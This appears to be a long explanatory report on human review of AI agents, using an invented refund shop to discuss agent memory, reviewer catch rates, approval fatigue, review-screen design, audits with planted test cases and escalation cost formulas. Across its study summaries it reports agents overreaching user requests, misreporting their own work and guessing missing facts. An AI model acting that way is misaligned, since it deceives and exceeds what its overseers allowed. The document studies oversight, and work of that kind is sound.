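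An agent can have a correction in front of it and still not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected preferences that users had expressed when correcting coding agents, then ran 29 checks of whether six models respected them in new tasks. With no record of the corrections, the agents complied 31.6% of the time. A standard memory tool that retrieved past corrections raised compliance to 42.5%, and putting all the rules in the working text raised it to 55.0%. The best method specified when each rule applied and used a checker to test the agent's behaviour against it, which raised compliance to 70.1%.

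The shop can also enforce the warranty rule in code, by having the orchestrator look up the warranty date and block the refund itself. The shop no longer has to rely on the model's memory for any correction that can be turned into a check like this.

### When approvals teach the wrong lesson

Suppose Ana, a reviewer, approves a $180 refund without a photo because she knows the courier has damaged this customer's parcels before. If the memory system stores this as "regular customers don't need photos", it creates a standing permission that Ana never gave. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an earlier assistant, Janus, that turned single decisions into broader rules. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suitable for one case might not fit a later one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the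 same authorisation may carry different weight on different days, even for an apparently identical task.

Some systems limit the scope of an approval or correction. With *SkillGuard* (2026), a user can allow an action once or for the whole session, and a session approval keeps the limits of the original permission. *MindMemOS* (2026) does not save corrections to lasting memory if they matter only to the current task. For refunds, the shop can stop memory from granting permission at all. A past approval may influence what the model proposes, but the orchestrator should use its own rules to decide whether a payment needs human review.

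Careless approvals cause a different problem if the shop stores approved cases as examples of correct work. Xiong and colleagues tested this kind of memory in an agent that answers questions about health records. With a fixed set of 100 examples, the agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. When it added every finished case to its memory, accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it added only cases whose answers matched the known correct ones, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards, so the differences between these scores are more useful than the scores themselves. If a reviewer approves everything, the shop stores every case, including those with mistakes, and the agent can copy those mistakes into later cases, which are then stored too.

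A lenient filter may not be enough. When another model chose which examples to keep, the health-records agent improved, but a driving agent did worse than with its fixed memory (37.0% against 40.5%). The shop should therefore take its examples from cases that someone has checked carefully, rather than from all approvals. The same applies to training data, where *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if developers treat tired reviewers' quick approvals as successes, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review less likely.

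Agents can also write bad lessons for themselves. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the rejection, the agent might store advice to reorder the steps and try again. In selected retail tasks where the agent had retrieved a wrong lesson, removing or correcting the lesson made it less likely to repeat the error. Requiring two models to approve each lesson before storage kept out 88% of the wrong lessons, but also 18% of the right ones.

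### Why a changed memory is a changed agent

Tablan and colleagues also let each model use the rules that the other had accumulated. Mistral Large, which had solved 6.4% of tasks without memory, solved 28.9% with Sonnet's rules. A company that relied on the earlier test would have badly underestimated what its agent could do with those rules. With a bad set of rules, the company could overestimate the agent instead.

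If the shop adds the warranty rule after reviewing 10,000 refunds, those reviews show how the agent performed before the change. They are still somewhat useful, since a warranty rule shouldn't affect a refund for a parcel lost in the post. But the shop would have to test that assumption, because the agent could wrongly apply the rule to a case that only looks like a warranty claim.

An agent that rewrites its rules after every case may improve quickly, but its performance is harder to measure because its record covers a slightly different agent each day. *TellOnce* froze the memory before its final tests. The shop can do something similar by collecting corrections during the week, checking them together and releasing them as a numbered version. Stored facts can keep changing in the meantime, as long as each affects only the customer or order it describes.

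For each refund, the orchestrator should log the versions of the model and the rules, along with the memory entries it retrieved. Each entry also needs a label with its author, the case it came from and whether a person checked it. If wrong refunds suddenly increase, staff can then look for an entry that those cases share.

Some rules need an expiry date. "Accept late returns of Christmas gifts" should expire automatically in January, and a rule with no natural end can have a review date. The shop shouldn't count on the agent to ask whether an old rule still applies. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), agents that received feedback only before acting adapted poorly when users' preferences changed. They also needed corrections after their mistakes.

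Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the memory. Deleting the one bad rule may not be enough, because some systems, including the one that Tablan and colleagues tested, combine stored entries into new general rules. The shop also has to remove those rules and any examples it stored while the bad rule was in use, which it can find using the source labels. Rollback won't recover money the agent has already paid out, but it makes the shop's older evidence relevant again, provided that the model, the tools and the kinds of request have stayed the same.

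## How often human reviewers catch a wrong action

Review pays for itself at the shop only if reviewers catch enough wrong refunds, and they may catch far fewer than the shop expects. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, where researchers can plant an error in a session and count how many reviewers stop it.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automated checker for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the checker with people.

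The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, approving or rejecting the agent's requests as they arrived. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

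Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also gives the number that only the checker stopped (800) and the number that only the tester stopped (6), which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
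| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the company had used both the tester and the checker, and either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Adding a person to every session would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers also stopped only 5.2% of the commands that the checker allowed (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their misses had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands that the checker missed were probably hard for people to recognise too. A company can't work out how much a second reviewer adds from each reviewer's catch rate alone, because both may miss the same things.

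Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Part of the fall may come from differences between testers, since those who approve everything immediately reach the fiftieth request sooner. Tiredness can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

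### How far to trust the result

A shop's reviewers would probably do better than 13.6%. The testers were in an unfamiliar environment and had no project of their own to lose, while an employee who will have to explain a bad refund has a reason to look harder. Every session also involved coding, and a computer command is harder to read than "refund $140 on order 7731".

But other features of the study should have helped the testers. People are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. By contrast, a refund for a kettle that the customer cracked herself may look exactly like a proper one.

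Anthropic also had a product to promote, and the experiment supported a change the company was about to make. The checker's result seems to depend heavily on the commands chosen. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), 62.7% of one set of dangerous tasks still ended in harm with Claude Code's checker in use. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constantly asking people for approval doesn't work, but notes that the checker still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

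Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker stopped in the experiment, so the catch rates can't show which reviewer was more useful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

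### Higher catch rates in other experiments

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

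The design probably helped participants catch wrong actions, because more than a third of the actions were wrong, which frequently reminded them to pay attention, and the screen described each action in plain language. Participants spent only about eight seconds on each action. The study counted phoning the airport to confirm a flight as a wrong action, which is debatable, since many travellers would be glad of the call, and 88% of participants allowed it. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the wrong actions.

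They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, the shop's reviewers would hold up more than 50 good refunds a day.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something closer to a plausible but mistaken refund. They gave 36 people who knew Python six coding tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), even though the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

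In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Skill seemed to matter as well. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

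For the invented shop, where a review costs $1 and a wrong refund costs $60, these catch rates lead to very different decisions:

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common the errors were | Catch rate | Share of refunds the agent must get wrong before review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Hidden defects in two of six tasks, obvious ones in two more | 39% | 4.2% |
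| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people from outside software | Seven of 18 actions | 59.6% | 2.8% |

If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, reviewers as good as those in the last row would save the shop more than they cost. Reviewers like Anthropic's testers would cost $1,000 a day and save about $408. None of these rates applies directly to refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own reviewers to know whether they save it money.

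### How people answer requests at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

The two figures measure somewhat different things. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also comes before the work starts and describes the whole job, while a single request often interrupts someone who is busy. Still, the gap suggests that people are quite willing to say no when they have a real choice.

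According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Developers' own accounts are similar. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee complained that approving defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of respondents said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

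In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can miss a wrong action because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it hands over.

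Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of such a problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

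### Why reviewers miss errors

Habit is the most familiar explanation. After many harmless requests, people begin to approve without reading, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this change in records of real work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents proposed to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in those projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

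Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the period. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

Reviewers fall more easily into the habit of approving requests when errors are rare. If the refund agent gets five requests in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each request will see a wrong one about once every six or seven hours. The agent is right on all the others, so the reviewer comes to expect it to be right.

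Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that alertness can fade quickly. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and across all the tasks an earlier obvious failure made almost no difference (40% against 39%), so the pattern needs a larger test. If the pattern is real, reviewers might miss a larger share of errors as an agent improves, because fewer errors would give them fewer reminders to look.

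People also tend to defer to machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In a simulated emergency, students followed robots away from the fire exits.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordering a takeaway accepted the agent's record that it had put three items in the basket, though the basket on the website held only two. Participants had particular trouble when they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

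Sometimes even an attentive reviewer can't catch a wrong action, because the request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative requests in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but the reviewer never sees the code in the script. A refund reviewer has much the same problem if they get an amount and an order number but no photo of the damage.

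### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A reviewer can also lose the skill the job requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and a person has to take over.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good review takes attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work. People build those abilities by looking for evidence, doubting what they are told and making decisions themselves, and they do less of this when an agent does the work. Newcomers may never acquire those abilities.

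Suppose Ana, the shop's reviewer, decided refunds for years before the agent arrived. She knows which courier crushes parcels and what a faked crack looks like. After two years of approving the agent's proposals, she may be slower to spot these problems, and a colleague who joined after the agent may never have learned to spot them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to judge, whereas an agent requires them to approve actions in the middle of a long task, which is much harder to follow. They also consider the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust, and that no screen design will make up for shifts that are too long.

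The argument is plausible, but the evidence for lost skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Much of the cited evidence about AI comes from self-reports or from different tasks, such as an experiment on brain activity in essay writers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at finding hidden defects than people with less. Skill loss would also take months or years, so it can't explain why Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. Shorter shifts might reduce the decline within a session, but maintaining skills would require having people decide some cases from scratch.

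### Approving less and monitoring more

Anthropic interprets the low level of scrutiny more hopefully in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still overseeing the agent by watching its work, ready to step in.

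Claude Code also paused to ask questions, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful, but a company shouldn't count them all as safety checks, because the agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of these pauses and asking for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%.

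In the larger sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because the classifying model sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when it had none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

Other research confirms that many developers monitor their agents. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent as it works. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that oversight included live monitoring, limits set in advance, joint planning and review afterwards. A developer who approves every request without reading it may still supervise the agent in one of these ways.

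It is less clear whether monitoring makes up for the missing approvals. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without a close look, and no more likely to use protections such as restricted access. Their respondents interrupted mostly to keep the work on course, with 65% doing so when the agent misunderstood the task but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often just because they take on harder tasks.

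Monitoring also works less well for refunds than for coding, because the refund agent may pay within seconds. Watching all 1,000 cases closely enough to interrupt in time would take about as much work as approving them. So if the shop stops approving individual refunds, it will have to rely mainly on limits in code and on later audits.

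## Making human review more effective

A reviewer who sees only "refund $140 on order 7731" has almost no information to judge it by. A company can improve the screen reviewers use and change how they work. Researchers have tested several review screens with AI agents, mostly in small studies, but most of the advice on how reviewers should work comes from other fields.

### What the screen shows

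Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave each screen to 20 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asked to send the auditor report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name all looked fine, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

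| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

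The last screen showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It linked that statement to the steps that supported it and left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. The benefit of rearranging them is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. Rearranging didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 on both of the fuller screens.

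People also rejected more proper requests as the screens got fuller. At these rates, if the shop's agent got 5% of refunds wrong, moving from the barest screen to the fullest would stop about 15 more wrong refunds a day and hold up about 55 more good ones. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on a difference of seven requests out of 120, and reviewers who see fewer bad requests would probably reject fewer good ones. The shop should measure both effects before it calls a new screen an improvement.

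### Two screens for the same refund

Here is how the shop might present the $140 refund for the broken coffee grinder:

| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | pay_refund(7731, 140.00) | "Pay $140 to the customer's original card for one coffee grinder" |
| Evidence | The agent's summary: "Faulty item, refund complies with policy" | The customer's own message, the order record and the shop's refund rule |
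| What is unusual | Not shown | "Second refund to this address this month" |
| What is missing | Not shown | "The customer has sent no photo or video of the fault" |
| What nobody can undo | Not shown | "The shop can't take this payment back" |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Pay, change the amount, send the warranty form, ask the customer a question, or reject with a reason |

The orchestrator should fill in the good screen from the saved call and the shop's records. If the model writes the description instead, it will probably repeat any mistake it has made about the case, and state it confidently.

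The "missing" row matters because agents guess at information they can't find. In six attempts at the aquarium task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three of those six users noticed.

In a second study, the same researchers compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This suggests that a refund screen should show whether the case meets each condition for a refund, and give less space to how the agent reached its proposal.

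Their third study suggests that how reviewers feel about a screen is an unreliable measure of how well it works. Twelve people found errors faster with a new screen built around the checklist than with the original one. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A good review screen also depends on the software behind it. Hossain and colleagues tested the program that traces where a file came from, and it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. In cases like those six, the screen should say "could not check", because a reviewer could take a blank space to mean that no violation was found.

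The wider set of choices addresses a common complaint, that reviewers can only approve or reject an action. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and handles files for a user. Four of the 12 people who tried it wanted a third option.

### Reviewing a plan, a step or a result

Reviewing a plan seems to take the least effort, since one decision covers the whole task. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review plans by having 248 of them supervise a simulated assistant through six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

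Between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. One of these plans put two currency trades into a single step. The software could run only one action per step, so the second trade never happened. The plan read well, and a reviewer could catch the flaw only by remembering this limit.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. In the currency task, it raised the success rate from 0% to 10–13%. In an alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, some people's edits made it worse, and the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

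Correcting individual actions helped most on a task involving a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. He et al. conclude that human involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. But the overall effect was small. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% with involvement in both planning and execution. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by current standards. A current model would make fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws might be harder to see.

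Checking an agent's work only at the end wastes time when an early mistake spoils everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents both with a single check at the end and with several checks during the task. They chose when to place the extra checks by weighing the time each would take against the work it might save. With the extra checks, tasks took 13.5% less time, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study doesn't show that people caught more errors.

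*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests previewing the plan before consequential work begins and confirming individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. It also recommends designs that favour drafts and staged execution. The shop could stage its refunds by holding approved ones until the evening, so that a reviewer who has second thoughts can still cancel one.

Magentic-UI combines all three kinds of review. The user can edit the plan, must approve actions that may be irreversible, and can check the final answer against a record of the work. The system completed 30.3% of 162 test tasks alone and 51.9% when it could ask a simulated user for help, which it did in only 10% of tasks.

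That simulated user was another language model, with notes on how to solve each question. In 18% of tasks, it also supplied the final answer because the agent had none. The result shows that a little well-informed help can make a large difference, but not whether a real reviewer would stop a wrong payment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also analysed the sessions of 12 real users, who generally wanted the agent to ask for approval before high-risk actions such as payments. Six of them thought this unnecessary for adding an item to a basket.

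### Changing how reviewers work

Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group set rules in advance for whole types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They each answered about 11 requests, compared with 18 in the group that was asked about every action, yet they blocked fewer unrequested actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so having fewer requests may not have caused the lower catch rate, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

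*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects other remedies from research on automation, human attention and decision-making. It reports no trials of its own with agents, so a company that adopts these remedies should measure whether they work.

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's answer. Ana would read the customer's message and the order, decide whether to pay the refund, and then see the agent's proposal. The idea comes from a paper on people who receive advice from AI, who tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Reviewing this way takes about as long as doing the job without an agent, so the shop might use it for one case in 20. Those cases would also give Ana regular practice at deciding refunds herself, which the paper recommends for preserving skill.

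Grouping similar cases may also help. If the same courier crushed ten parcels, a reviewer can judge the refunds more easily side by side and is more likely to notice one that doesn't fit. An "approve all" button would be risky, because one careless click would approve all ten. The shop can show the cases together and still require a decision on each.

Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks can reduce tiredness. A limit on how long someone reviews without a break seems sensible because catch rates fell sharply within Anthropic's coding sessions, but nobody has established the right limit for refunds. Fifty requests would take the shop's reviewer 100 minutes. The shop could compare catch rates before and after a break and use the results to set its own limit.

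Deliberate friction means making the reviewer do some work before approving an action. For a $190 refund to a new card, the reviewer might have to enter which piece of evidence shows that the card belongs to the customer. If every $15 refund required this too, reviewers would soon paste the same answer each time, so the shop should keep the requirement for rare and serious actions.

Reviewers also need an incentive to check each case carefully. If the shop pays Ana by the number of cases she clears, she can earn more by leaving the photos unopened.

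### Measuring whether review is real

An agent may effectively act alone even when a company requires approval for every payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to document what an agent may do and how well people control it. Under the proposal, an agent counts as having human approval for every important action only if the logs show that the approval is substantive. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval.

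The evidence requested in the paper includes how long each decision took, how often reviewers edited or rejected proposals, whether the screen showed what the action would affect, and a second review of a sample of decisions. The paper is a working draft and sets no passing thresholds for these measures.

No single measure is enough to show whether reviewers are paying attention. A low correction rate (the share of reviewed actions that the reviewer changes or rejects) can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. The time spent on each case helps to tell these apart. If Ana takes four seconds over a case with a long message and three photos, she hasn't read it. It is more worrying if her review time keeps falling while approvals stay constant, or if it doesn't rise for complicated cases. The shop can also log whether she opened the photos. But once reviewers know that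 the shop flags fast decisions, they can leave a case open without reading it. Managers may also be tempted to use the same logs to judge staff performance.

Results from inserted test cases are harder to fake. The shop puts proposals it knows are wrong into the queue and counts how many each reviewer stops. Hsu and colleagues specify that the software must block these proposals from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves them.

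If 5 in 1,000 refunds are wrong, a reviewer who checks 240 requests a day will see only about one real mistake. Adding five test cases a day would cost $5 in review time and give 100 results in 20 working days. If the reviewer stopped 60 of the 100 test cases, the true catch rate for such cases would probably be between 50% and 70%.

The tests have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. An obvious error, such as a $14,000 refund for a kettle, would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are, so the shop should adapt wrong refunds it has found. It should tell the reviewer the correct answer soon after each test, and count how many good refunds the reviewer blocks in the same period, since someone who expects tests may start rejecting everything. It also has to keep the tests out of the agent's memory and performance record, or the agent may learn from invented cases.

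### When errors are very rare

The experiments don't show whether any screen can keep a person alert through 200 correct refunds in a row, because errors were common in all of them. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, half of the plans in He and colleagues' study were flawed, and two-thirds of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of summaries were wrong. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

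Inserted tests partly address this problem by making errors less rare. With five a day, the reviewer would see a wrong proposal about once in 40 cases instead of once in 200. It is still unclear whether this keeps people alert to the agent's real mistakes or only to the kinds the shop thinks to insert.

For the shop, the objection is also an argument against reviewing every request. At 5 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests, reviewing them all already costs more than the mistakes do. If the shop could pick out 100 requests that contained four of the day's five mistakes, its reviewers would have a tenth of the work and would find a mistake in one of every 25 requests they checked.

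## Choosing which actions go to a person

The shop's 33 hours of daily review would take nearly six people, since few people can review carefully for more than about six hours a day. If the shop employs only one reviewer, that person can check about 180 requests, and the shop has to choose which ones. If it picks them at random and the agent gets 5 requests in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer would see only about one of the five mistakes.

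### Fixed rules

The simplest approach is to decide in advance which actions need a person. The shop might use rules like these:

| What the rule depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | Payments may need approval, but order lookups never do |
| Amount | A person approves any refund over $100 |
| Reversibility | A person approves any refund to a card other than the one used for the order |
| Data touched | A person approves any change to a customer's address or bank details |
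| Kind of customer | A person handles anyone who mentions an injury or a lawyer |

Code can apply these rules, and a reviewer can see at once why a case has arrived. Rules about customers need care, because if the shop reviewed every request from one postcode, honest people who live there would wait longer for their money.

Fixed rules are also crude. The $100 rule stops a $110 refund for a parcel that the courier admits losing, but lets through a $90 refund for a kettle that may not be the one in the photo. Many designs therefore add a measure of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a common version, in which an action goes to a person if confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than the agent may spend alone.

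Any one condition is enough to escalate an action, so this rule escalates at least as many actions as its broadest condition would alone. A refund is hard to reverse, so a literal reading would send all 1,000 requests to a person. To avoid that, the shop would have to count only unusual payments as "irreversible", such as those to a new card. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) reverses the rule, so that the system automates an action only if it passes every test. One test is whether there is enough authority for the decision, and the system escalates if authorities conflict. For the shop, these could be two conflicting versions of the refund policy.

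People seem to reserve approval for risky actions. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published designs for running coding agents in repeated cycles. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or on live systems. In 70% of the designs, the main check on the work was a test or a fixed rule that code could apply, which may be why so few involved a person. The designs came from a single public catalogue and Macedo classified them alone, so the percentages may not hold for other agents.

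### What one review is worth

To set the limits in its fixed rules, the shop needs to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, d the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review.

Without review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With review, the shop pays c and still loses money on the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper option when

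(1 − p) × L × d > c

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the rule for a perfect reviewer (d = 1), which is to escalate when p is below 1 − c/L. With a $60 loss and a $1 review, the break-even point is again one error in 60. The table shows how high the chance of error must be to justify review at two lower catch rates. The second is the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

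| Refund | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 8.3% | 49% |
| $60 | 2.1% | 12.3% |
| $190 | 0.7% | 3.9% |

We can use the same formula to check the shop's $100 approval threshold. With a catch rate of 80%, $100 is right if the agent gets 1.25% of refunds wrong, whatever their size. If it gets 5% wrong, the threshold should be $25. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the threshold would be $250, which is more than the agent can pay, so the amount alone would never justify a review.

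Reviewers also reject good refunds. If they do this at rate f and each wrong rejection costs G, review has to satisfy a stricter condition:

(1 − p) × L × d > c + p × f × G

Suppose a wrong rejection costs the shop $10 in staff time and goodwill, and reviewers reject 6% of good refunds, about the rate in the permission experiment with people from outside the software industry. If reviewers catch 80% of bad refunds, these wrong rejections raise the minimum chance of error that justifies reviewing a $60 refund from 2.1% to 3.3%.

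A different formula applies when the reviewer ignores the agent's proposal and decides from scratch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives one for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the agent should hand over a finished answer when its own chance of being right is below q − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss from a wrong answer. For a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, the threshold for a $60 refund is 95.3%, so asking about a refund that the agent has a 96% chance of getting right would, on average, cost more than it saved.

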